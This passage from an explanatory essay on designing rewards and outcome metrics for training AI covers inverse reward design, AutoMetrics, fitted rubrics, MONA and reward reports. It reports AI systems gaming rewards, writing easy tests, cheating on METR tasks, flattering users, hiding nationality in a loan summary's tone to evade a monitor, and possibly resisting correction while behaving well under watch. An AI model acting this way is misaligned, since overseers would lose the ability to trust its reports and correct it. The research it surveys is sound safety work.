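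The gap remained after the researchers searched until new criteria added almost nothing, improved the wording of the criteria and tried stronger models as judges. They also tried to remove clues unrelated to quality, such as the time of posting, although nobody can be sure they removed them all. They claim to have ruled out several explanations for the gap, including missing or badly worded criteria, but they don't claim that what remains is tacit knowledge, which people have but can't express.

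In one experiment, language models wrote 18 responses to each prompt, and a criteria-based model and a directly trained model each ranked them. On average, the criteria-based model placed the directly trained model's top response around the 70th percentile, while the directly trained model placed the criteria-based model's top response around the 60th. For stories, the written criteria favoured dialogue, rising action and a payoff, while the directly trained model gave more weight to rhythm, ambiguity and voice. A system trained on the criteria might lose some of those last three qualities, but the researchers haven't yet tested this by training one.

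These results suggest that a designer will struggle to spell out everything that matters in a list of rules and guardrails, however capable the AI system is. However, citations and upvotes are themselves measured outcomes. An editor who rewards a system for stories that readers like doesn't have to define rhythm or voice, because the readers' choices already reflect them. This gives outcome metrics an advantage over written rules, provided that the readers want what the editor wants. The study gives some reason to doubt that they will, because the criteria that predicted an academic paper's citations agreed only weakly with those that predicted its prizes.

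### One rule and many ratings

Designers have several advantages over raters. They can take months to decide and consult colleagues, and they judge one rule instead of thousands of outputs. They also see totals, which can reveal what no single case would, and they can change the rule when the totals look wrong.

The third advantage is that a designer can detect small effects by comparing many conversations. Suppose a support agent's new style of answer raises the share of customers who later phone the company from 2% to 3%. A rater reading one conversation couldn't notice the change. With 100,000 customers receiving each style, the difference is about 14 times its standard error, so a designer would almost certainly detect it if someone were counting the phone calls.

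Against this, raters make many separate mistakes, and some of these cancel out. Suppose the true quality of an answer is *q*, and each of *n* raters gives it the score

$$X_i = q + b + \varepsilon_i$$

where *b* is a bias that all the raters share and ε is a personal error with an average of zero and a variance of σ². If the personal errors are independent, the expected squared error of the average score is

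$$E\left[(\bar{X}-q)^2\right] = b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

Adding raters shrinks the variance term toward zero but leaves the squared bias unchanged. With a bias of 0.5 and a variance of 4, the expected squared error is 4.25 for one rater, 0.65 for ten, and just over 0.25, the squared bias, for ten thousand.

A metric computed from many logged events has little noise, so nearly all of its error is bias, and that bias is present in every episode of training. A metric with a bias of 1 has a squared error of 1, which is lower than the squared error of up to five of these raters combined but higher than that of six. An outcome metric is therefore the better choice only if its bias is small, and collecting more data won't reduce that bias.

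The comparison with metric designers is less favourable to raters than it looks, because raters' errors are rarely independent. Raters follow the same guidelines and are often impressed by the same things. In RLHF, the reward model then repeats their shared mistakes on every output.

How a metric's bias varies across actions matters more than the size of the bias. If a metric overrates every action by the same amount, training is unaffected, because only differences between actions count. The metric distorts training when it overrates some actions more than others, as the surrogate index did with clickbait.

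One benefit of repetition is that a single correction to the metric applies to every later episode. To correct a bias that thousands of raters share, a company would have to retrain or replace them. The size of this benefit depends on whether designers notice the error while they can still correct it.

### Byrnes's reply to Silver and Sutton

Silver and Sutton's proposal relies heavily on users' feedback to keep correcting the reward. In a podcast interview, Silver applied this to the well-known story of an AI system that covers the world in paperclips because somebody told it to make as many as possible. He said that a system that responded to people's distress would start to optimise for something else once the paperclips began to upset them. He added that a great deal of research remained to be done.

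Steven Byrnes, who studies how to give reinforcement-learning agents acceptable goals, argues in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) that this wouldn't work for very capable systems. His criticism is more interesting because he agrees with Silver and Sutton that powerful AI will probably learn mostly from experience.

He begins with their example of a user who wants to get fitter. If the reward counts steps on a wearable tracker, a system could strap the tracker to a paint-shaking machine. If it measures sleep, the system could drug the user. Adding the user's satisfaction to the reward doesn't solve the problem, because a system can also pressure people into giving good feedback.

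Developers currently deal with such failures by switching the system off, changing the reward and trying again. Byrnes thinks this will keep working for some time, then fail suddenly and perhaps irreversibly when a system can plan well enough to treat its developers' corrections as another obstacle and behave well while people are watching.

He applies the same reasoning to a reward that adjusts itself. Suppose it can put different weights on 100 measurements, from body mass index to company profits. If every possible set of weights leads to dangerous behaviour, a situation he calls "a 100-dimensional snake pit", a clever way of choosing among them doesn't help.

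In a later post, *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes extends the objection to nearly every reward that depends only on visible behaviour and the state of the world, which includes all outcome metrics. A penalty for lying, he argues, works out as a penalty for getting caught lying. If a lie gains *g*, costs *L* when somebody detects it, and has a chance *d* of detection, it pays on average whenever

$$d < \frac{g}{L}$$

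With a gain of 1 and a penalty of 10, lying has a positive expected value if the chance of detection is below 10%. A larger penalty lowers that threshold, but no penalty deters a lie that nobody can detect.

Byrnes claims that every set of weights is bad, and he supports this with examples of what happens when a system pushes a reward as far as it will go. The best answer to him is that a reward can be terrible at that extreme and still do good for a while, like the incomplete proxies in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. Designers then only need a metric that is safe until the next revision, as long as they revise it in time. On this view, they don't have to foresee every strategy, so there is much less reason to think they must match the system's ability.

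Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell state that this answer holds only if the system doesn't interfere when people try to correct it. Byrnes expects a sufficiently capable system to interfere. So the two sides disagree less about metrics than about whether future systems will leave people able to notice a problem and act on it. Byrnes is reasoning about systems that don't exist yet, and he doesn't apply his argument to today's language models. He thinks people can mostly take those models' apparent good nature at face value because they learned it from human writing.

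Byrnes doesn't think the problem is impossible either. People often refuse to do something shameful even when nobody would find out, and he sees this as a sign that some kind of reward can produce real concern for others. He suspects that the human version of this reward depends on what people think as well as what they do, and an outcome metric by definition doesn't measure what they think.

Replying to a reader in 2025, Byrnes guessed that the dishonesty of OpenAI's o3 model came from a minor fault in its training, which the big companies would correct very soon without any new ideas. More than a year later, GPT-5.6 Sol was still cheating on METR's tasks. He seems to have been too optimistic about how well ordinary correction works, though the people at METR who read those runs could easily see what was wrong.

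## Ways to correct or delegate the choice

Changing a metric after it fails works only if somebody notices the failure in time. Researchers have therefore looked for methods that depend less on the designer getting the metric right. A system could treat the metric as a clue to what its designer wanted. Users could adjust the reward, or another AI could write it. People could also approve a system's actions before anyone knows the results. All of these methods still need someone to make a judgment.

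### The metric as a clue

An ordinary system maximises its reward in every situation, including ones the designer never considered. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a system should instead treat the reward as evidence about the designer's aims. In the paper's example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She expects only grass and dirt, so her reward doesn't mention lava. A robot that takes this reward literally may drive straight into lava. But Alice expected no lava, so she would have written the same reward whether or not she minded it. A robot that took this into account could infer that the reward doesn't show whether she minds lava.

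The method starts from a model of how designers choose a reward:

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, M) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, E\left[w^{*}\cdot\phi(\xi)\right]\right)$$

*M* is the design environment, the setting for which the designer wrote the reward. ξ is one complete course of behaviour, such as a route across a map, and φ(ξ) lists its measured features, such as the number of steps and the squares of grass crossed. The designer's true weights on those features are *w*\*, so *w*\*·φ(ξ) is the route's true worth to her. The weights she wrote down are *w̃*. *E* averages the true worth over the behaviour that a system produces in *M* when it optimises *w̃*. β measures how good she is at choosing rewards. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and dividing the right-hand side by its total over all the rewards she could have written gives a probability.

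A designer is more likely to write a reward if it leads to results in *M* that she would like. Suppose she is choosing between two rewards, and one leads to behaviour worth 1 point more to her. If β is 2, she picks the better reward about 88% of the time, and if β is 0, she picks at random. The Bradley–Terry model of raters uses the same curve.

The system then reasons backwards from the reward to the aim. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a candidate aim *w* is

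$$P(w \mid \tilde w, M) \propto P(\tilde w \mid w, M)\,P(w)$$

where *P*(*w*) is how plausible the aim was beforehand. Adding up over every reward the designer could have written is very slow, because the system would have to work out what behaviour each one leads to. One shortcut is to pretend that the designer demonstrated the behaviour her reward produces in *M*. The more the system trusts her as a designer, the more demonstrations it pretends to have seen.

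Suppose, with invented figures, that a company rewards a chatbot for return visits. Its designers might want people to come back for any reason (aim A), or only because the chatbot helped them (aim B). Everyone who came back in the data they worked with had been glad of the help, so both aims explain the choice of metric equally well. If A and B were equally plausible beforehand, each still has a probability of one half. Then the chatbot finds a new strategy, which is to stop halfway through its advice and promise the rest tomorrow. This is worth +10 under A and −20 under B, so its expected value is

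$$\tfrac12(10)+\tfrac12(-20)=-5$$

A chatbot that took the metric literally would score the strategy at +10 and adopt it, while one that used inverse reward design would score it at −5 and reject it, because carrying on as before scores 0.

The answer depends on the starting probabilities. If the designers had seemed 80% likely to hold aim A, the expected value would be +4 and the chatbot would go ahead. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wanted more caution. They point out that maximising the expected value is the same as using a single average set of weights, which discards the uncertainty the system has worked out. Their robot instead considered a sample of plausible aims and chose the route whose worst result across those aims was best. By that rule, the chatbot would refuse the strategy even at 80%. Somebody has to decide how cautious the system should be, just as Rudner's scientists had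 to decide how much evidence was enough.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on simulated maps. The design map had only dirt, grass and a target, while 5% of each test map was lava. When the robot's sensors could identify the terrain, it reliably avoided the lava. It also did well in a harder version, where it had no lava detector and received only 50 numbers describing each square. It did worse if the reward depended on a classifier that first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target. The labels aren't a simple weighted sum of the 50 numbers, so the robot had more difficulty working out which aims fitted the reward.

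The researchers tested inverse reward design without human designers, picking some of the rewards at random and writing the others themselves. They modelled a designer's errors as independent, but real errors can be systematic. In Booth's experiment, most people overlooked how rewards add up, and more than half ended up with a reward that failed in a layout it was supposed to handle. Applying inverse reward design to those rewards would mean assuming that they led to good behaviour in that layout, which would give a wrong estimate of what the participants wanted.

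It also assumes that the designer knows the true reward "implicitly", as *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) puts it. Alice does, since she would answer at once if the robot stopped at the edge of the lava and asked whether to cross. The agronomist who can't tell whether a change in soil fungi is good or bad couldn't answer a question about it. The method therefore helps when the designer failed to foresee a situation, but not when nobody can assess the result.

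Someone also has to supply the candidate aims. If a hospital's algorithm considers only different ways of counting costs, it can't infer that the hospital wanted to find the sickest patients. A robot cautious enough to avoid unfamiliar lava will also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold, and many of the strategies that Silver and Sutton hope for would look equally unfamiliar. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that systems will need to query the designer.

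Another way to help designers is to let them write rewards that each only have to work in one environment. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) does this, then combines the rewards by treating each as evidence about the same aim. A company could have one metric for new customers and another for long-time subscribers without working out a formula that suits both, though each metric would still have to suit its own group.

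### Ratings and metrics as the same kind of choice

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) extends this idea to almost any behaviour that reveals what people want. It treats each act as a choice from a set of options, and assumes that people are more likely to choose options with better results. To learn from a choice, a system needs to know what the options were and what behaviour each one stands for.

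| What a person does | Options | What the choice stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Compares two outputs | The two outputs | The preferred output |
| Demonstrates a task | Every way of doing the task | The demonstration |
| Switches off a robot | Switch it off or do nothing | Stopping there instead of carrying on |
| Writes a reward | Every reward the designer might have written | What the robot does in the design environment with that reward |

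A rater who picks an answer and a designer who picks a metric give the same kind of evidence, and one formula covers both. This supports the view that choosing a metric is a form of human feedback. It also suggests that developers can use both ratings and outcome metrics, because a system can combine several kinds of evidence by multiplying their probabilities. In the environments that Jeon and colleagues tested, demonstrations were most useful at the start, when the system knew little about the aim, and comparisons were better for refining that knowledge later.

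A system can identify a rater's options much more easily than a designer's, because the rater's two answers are on the screen while the metrics a designer might have chosen are mostly in her head. Jeon and colleagues warn that a system may misidentify such options. For example, if a system assumed that AdLlama's makers could just as easily have trained on purchases, it would conclude that they cared more about clicks than about purchases. They add that a system with a wrong enough model of the person may infer a worse reward than a designer would have written by hand.

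### Letting users adjust the reward

Silver and Sutton suggest giving part of the choice to users. In their scheme, a neural network takes in what happens between the system, the user and the environment, and returns a reward. It can select and combine grounded signals to suit the user's goal, and the user's feedback can change how it does so. A simplified version has two levels. At the lower level, the system learns behaviour that maximises

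$$R_\theta=\theta_1 g_1+\theta_2 g_2+\dots+\theta_n g_n$$

where each *g* is a grounded signal, such as steps taken or hours of sleep, and each θ is its weight. At the upper level, the scheme adjusts the weights to make the user's feedback as favourable as possible.

Suppose a fitness assistant starts with a high weight on steps and recommends a run at 5:30 every morning. After a week, the user reports she is exhausted. The scheme raises the weight on sleep, and the assistant learns to suggest a lunchtime walk instead. The user never had to say how many steps an hour of sleep is worth. This is an advantage over a fixed metric, because another user might happily give up the sleep.

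In a footnote, Silver and Sutton allow that one can treat the user's feedback as the system's overall reward and the other signals as a means to it. On that reading, people again judge the outcomes. They do so after the event, so they can take account of what happened, but they can report only what they notice. They may also like being flattered, as did many of the users who gave GPT-4o's answers a thumbs-up. Byrnes's objection that a capable system could pressure people into giving good feedback also applies.

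Silver and Sutton expect a small amount of human feedback to guide a large amount of learning, but so little feedback can't determine many reward weights. If a user gives one satisfaction score a week and the reward has 100 adjustable weights, many different sets of weights would fit the year's 52 scores equally well, even if the scores were perfectly consistent. The developer's starting values or other users' scores would have to determine which set is used. The developer also decides which signals are available, what question to ask the user and how quickly the answers change the reward.

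Users may not want what is good for other people either. A landlord might like a system that sets rents, while his tenants would have no way to change it. Jeon and colleagues note that letting users change a reward takes control away from designers. That may be fine for a household robot but not for a car, where designers may need to fix some safety constraints in advance. They call it an open question how to combine the preferences of different groups.

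### Metrics written by AI

Sutton argued in 2019 that AI advances most when researchers stop building in their own ideas. In *The Reward Problem*, Mathewson (2024) applies this to rewards and argues that people should stop writing them by hand. His examples show how much work people have put into rewards, even for games. Experts at OpenAI chose and weighted several signals for a program that played the video game Dota 2. A version rewarded only for winning and losing learned about ten times more slowly. Sony's racing program earned rewards for progress around the track and learned to sit behind a fast opponent rather than risk a crash, so the team added a reward for overtaking. Even Go needed a small decision, because its rule sets give different results in rare cases and the programmers had to pick one that a computer could score.

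*Eureka* (2023), by Ma and colleagues, was an early attempt to delegate this work to a language model. GPT-4 wrote reward code for simulated robots, software trained the robots with it, and GPT-4 revised the code based on the results. Its rewards outperformed those written by human experts on most tasks. But people supplied the fitness measure used to rank its attempts at each task, such as how fast a robot moved forward. They had therefore already chosen the goal, and GPT-4 only had to find a reward that made it easier to learn, much as OpenAI's experts had done for Dota 2.

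Ryan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AutoMetrics*, address cases where people can't supply such a measure but have given a few dozen reactions, such as thumbs up or down. A language model first drafts 17 ways of judging the output, most of them based on written criteria. The method adds candidates from a library of 48 existing metrics and keeps the 30 that seem most relevant. It then looks for the weights *w* that make the combined score vary most closely with people's reactions *y*:

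$$w=\arg\max_{\lVert w\rVert=1}\operatorname{cov}(Xw,y)^2$$

Here *X* contains each candidate's score for each output. The method keeps the five candidates with the largest weights, refits them, and discards any AI-written metric with a negative weight.

Ryan and colleagues compared the results with those of a language model that followed the instructions originally given to human judges. They measured agreement with people using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings put every pair in the same order and 0 if they are unrelated. These are the results with Qwen3-32B.

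| Task | Human reaction | AutoMetrics | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product descriptions | Thumbs up or down | 0.382 | 0.272 |
| Travel plans | Score from 1 to 5 | 0.365 | 0.276 |
| Chatbot answers | Score from 1 to 5 | 0.342 | 0.334 |
| Simplified sentences | Score from 1 to 100 | 0.316 | 0.294 |
| Code suggestions | Accepted or rejected | 0.145 | 0.025 |

AutoMetrics did best each time, but none of these scores is high. Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.382 means that about 69% of pairs were in the right order, and 0.145 means about 57%. The lowest score is for code suggestions, the only task in the table where the human signal was people's behavior rather than a stated judgment. With a different model, GPT-4o mini, the score for travel plans was slightly below zero.

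Ryan and colleagues also used the method to improve an AI agent for a simulated airline help desk. The agent solved 60% of the test tasks at first, 68% after tuning with the true measure of success, and 72% after tuning with AutoMetrics. The margins of error were 11 and 6 points, so the last two results are about equal. However, AutoMetrics had learned its own criteria from the true success scores of 200 earlier runs, so those criteria still depended on a definition of success that people had written.

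In this respect AutoMetrics resembles the surrogate index, which predicts an outcome that is hard to measure from others that are easier to measure. Somebody still has to choose the outcome and collect reactions from the right people. The method needs only about 80 reactions to reach its usual accuracy, so a company could easily collect them from its own staff in an afternoon. But Ryan and colleagues advise collecting them from people who represent the intended users, and having experts remove criteria that match the data only by chance.

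### Rubrics fitted to expert writing

A language model can also be a poor judge of writing. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (October 2026), Li, Jin and colleagues, mostly at Meta, removed one section from each of a set of good academic papers and had GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 write a replacement. When asked which version was better, the same two models preferred the AI's text to the original in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on the writer and the judge. The researchers then had a language model write a rubric, or list of scoring criteria, for each missing section. With these rubrics, the AI's text won every time.

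Li and colleagues assume that the expert's version was better, but their explanation for the rubrics' failure is convincing. Each rubric listed the paper's claims, methods and results, so an introduction that squeezed in the whole paper scored higher than one whose author had sensibly left things out.

To correct rubrics that scored AI text above expert writing, researchers gave another model the instructions for writing the rubrics, along with examples where the AI's text had outscored the expert's. The model revised the instructions to make expert writing score higher. Within five revisions, on papers the model hadn't seen, the expert's text went from trailing by an average of 4.2 points to leading by 2.76. The new rubrics rewarded concise writing and a clear sense of what belongs in each section.

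The researchers then trained a mid-sized model, Qwen3.5-27B, on the fitted rubrics. In blind comparisons on their own papers, they preferred the trained model's sections to the untrained model's by 16 to 2. For story continuations, they preferred the trained model's by 19 to 1. The tests were small and the researchers did the grading themselves, but the margins are wide.

The fitted rubrics had gaps as well. Li and colleagues scaled the scores so that the expert's text always received 10. After one round of training on paper sections, the model's score on the rubrics it had trained on rose from 8.1 to 11.0, apparently better than the experts. On a new set, which the researchers fitted to the faults that remained, it scored only 7.0, down from 10.4 before training. Training on both sets brought that score back up to 10.4. In the story task, the trained model's sentences averaged 27 words,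 against 17 for the human authors and 13 before training. Like the makers of AdLlama, the researchers added a guardrail after they saw the harm. Their program compares features such as sentence length with the human original, and it brought the average down to about 20.

People exercise judgment in this method by choosing the experts. For stories, Li and colleagues fitted the rubrics to authors with credentials such as Pulitzer and Nobel prizes, and for encyclopedia articles they used pages that Wikipedia's editors had rated highly. Under the fitted rubrics for academic papers, the best human papers outscored GPT-5.6 by 1.39 points but the weakest by only 0.37, so bad examples would have given the method little to learn from. Spangher and colleagues found that prizes and citations reward rather different papers, so choosing experts by citations might have produced different rubrics.

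This method also has a ceiling, because it stops when it can no longer find a difference in favour of the experts. It can train a model to write more like a prizewinner, but it provides no evidence about what would be better still.

### An agent that designs its own test

Li and colleagues also tested whether an AI agent can decide what to measure. They asked Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 to build benchmarks for AI research agents, each with ten tasks, and to improve them over ten rounds. In one run the agent chose everything itself. In the others, a person gave it either one sentence about what to test, or detailed instructions and selected sources. Claude Opus 5, which had not helped build the benchmarks, then attempted the finished versions.

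| Benchmark | Human direction | Claude Opus 5's score |
|---|---|---|
| Subject chosen by the agent | None | 98.0 |
| Does an author's reply resolve a reviewer's criticism? | One sentence | 83.1 |
| The same | Detailed | 65.9 |
| Can an AI avoid research ideas that have already failed? | One sentence | 90.7 |
| The same | Detailed | 84.4 |

A benchmark on which a strong model scores 98 can't show how it differs from a stronger one. But an agent could get low scores by setting impossible tasks, so AI reviewers also checked whether the tasks were sound. They found one benchmark whose supporting files gave away the answers. They also found that the agent had cited a textbook chapter but saved only a university department's home page.

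The run without direction is a single run on a different subject, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of human help. The comparison between one sentence and detailed instructions is fairer. On the benchmark about replies to reviewers, Muse Spark itself scored 84.4 on the version built from one sentence and 43.5 on the one built from detailed instructions. Telling the agent what to measure helped only a little, and it needed much more help with how to measure it. The designers of Bing's and Google's metrics had difficulty with the same step. Li and colleagues expect models to need less human direction as they improve.

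### Approving actions before the results

Farquhar and his co-authors at Google DeepMind keep human judgment in the reward on purpose. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, are concerned with tricks that take several steps, where an early action makes a later reward easier to get. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages these because it credits each action with everything that follows. At step *i* it maximises

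$$r_i + E\left[\sum_{j>i}\gamma^{\,j-i}r_j\right]$$

where *r* is the reward at each step and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It drops the later rewards and maximises

$$r^{I}(s,a)+r^{A}(s,a)$$

for each action *a* in situation *s*. The first term is the immediate reward. The second is an overseer's estimate, made beforehand, of how much the action will help later on. A system trained this way can still carry out long plans, but it learns only plans whose steps looked promising to the overseer.

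In one MONA experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. It earned one reward for correct tests and another for passing them. Suppose, with invented figures, that a thorough set of tests and a trivially easy set each earn 1 point for being correct, and that the model's program then earns 0.6 on the thorough tests and 1 on the easy ones. Ordinary training is based on the totals, 1.6 and 2, so it teaches the model to write easy tests. MONA rewards the test-writing step by itself, where both sets earn 1, so the model gains nothing by making the tests easy.

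In the experiment, the model with ordinary training scored well on its own tests but badly on a separate set that the researchers had kept back. With MONA, it scored lower on its own tests but higher on the separate set. Both versions received the same reward for each step.

In another experiment, a model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected the loan using only the summary. The researchers had rigged the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow did so 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in its tone. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an English teacher's identical finances with suspicion, and then rejected the English one. A monitor looking for mentions of nationality found almost nothing. With MONA, changing the nationality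 made no difference to the decisions. (The monitor may not have caused the concealment. In one run the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model hid it anyway.)

These were small tests of an old model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, with only two steps each. In the programming test, the researchers told the model to be a bad programmer so that training had something to improve. A third experiment used longer sequences, but in a toy grid where an agent could block a camera with one box and collect a second reward. MONA also doesn't prevent tricks that need only one step, such as writing a program that recognises each test and prints the expected answer.

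Farquhar and colleagues got their most important result for outcome metrics when they replaced the overseer's opinion with a measured outcome. They gave the loan summary to a fixed copy of the model, let it decide on the loan, and used the outcome as the approval for the summary. The model being trained went back to hiding nationality in the summary's tone, because the fixed copy responded to the tone too. They conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer rather than on what happens when the system carries it out.

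Silver and Sutton call this kind of approval prejudgement and say it limits what rated systems can achieve. Farquhar and colleagues accept that limit. They illustrate it with Move 37, which DeepMind's AlphaGo played in 2016. The move baffled expert players and later proved brilliant, but an overseer would probably have marked it down. In Go, that would have done only harm, because winning was the right thing to reward. When the metric is flawed, an overseer may not be able to tell whether a baffling move is brilliant or is exploiting the flaw, and training with MONA loses both kinds of move.

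How much performance MONA loses depends on how often experts would reject a good plan, and nobody has measured that well outside games. MONA is a poor choice if the metric is sound and people judge plans badly, but it makes more sense if the metric is doubtful and a bad plan could do lasting damage. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought it was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time and recommended improving monitoring first.

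Farquhar and colleagues disagree with *RLHS*, the proposal to show people a simulated outcome before they rate an answer. Seeing the outcome can help people recognise a single misleading answer, but ratings based on it may also reward a system for arranging the outcome. Farquhar and colleagues would not let outcomes influence approval and would use other methods against misleading answers.

MONA's overseers can take their time and could use prediction markets or whole research projects to estimate whether an action will help. But designers have to divide the work into steps, and Farquhar and colleagues say each step should be the largest unit people can evaluate accurately. Designers therefore need to know the limits of their own judgment. The students who accepted nearly half of the wrong programs in Wen's experiment might have overestimated theirs.

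### Keeping a record

A more modest proposal, from *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) by Gilbert and colleagues, is for developers to document what a system optimises and the assumptions behind that choice, and to update the document as the system changes after release.

In an entry for AdLlama, the team could explain in two lines why it measured clicks instead of purchases and why it added a length penalty. It could also say what would make it reconsider, such as evidence that clicks on AdLlama's ads lead to fewer purchases than clicks on other ads. A new team member could then see that clicks were a substitute for purchases, and would have a reason to check whether they are still a good one.

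A record like this would have helped most at CarCorp, where the staff went from finding good leads to predicting credit scores above 500 without ever deciding to abandon the original goal. If someone had written down each change and the reason for it, the mismatch between the first goal and the last would have been easier to see. The record might not have changed the decision, since the dealers still wouldn't have shared their data.

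Developers can record only the alternatives and harms they have thought of. Before April 2025, a report on GPT-4o could have listed the thumbs-up signal and its weight, but not sycophancy test results, because OpenAI had no such test. A report can also become a formality that people complete after they have decided.

Who can read the report also matters. Mathewson asks who designs rewards and who lives with the resulting behaviour, and is most concerned about cases where these are different people. If the report stays inside the company, the people who live with the system can't object to anything in it. Publishing it would let them see what the company chose to measure, but they would still need a way to make the company change the metric.
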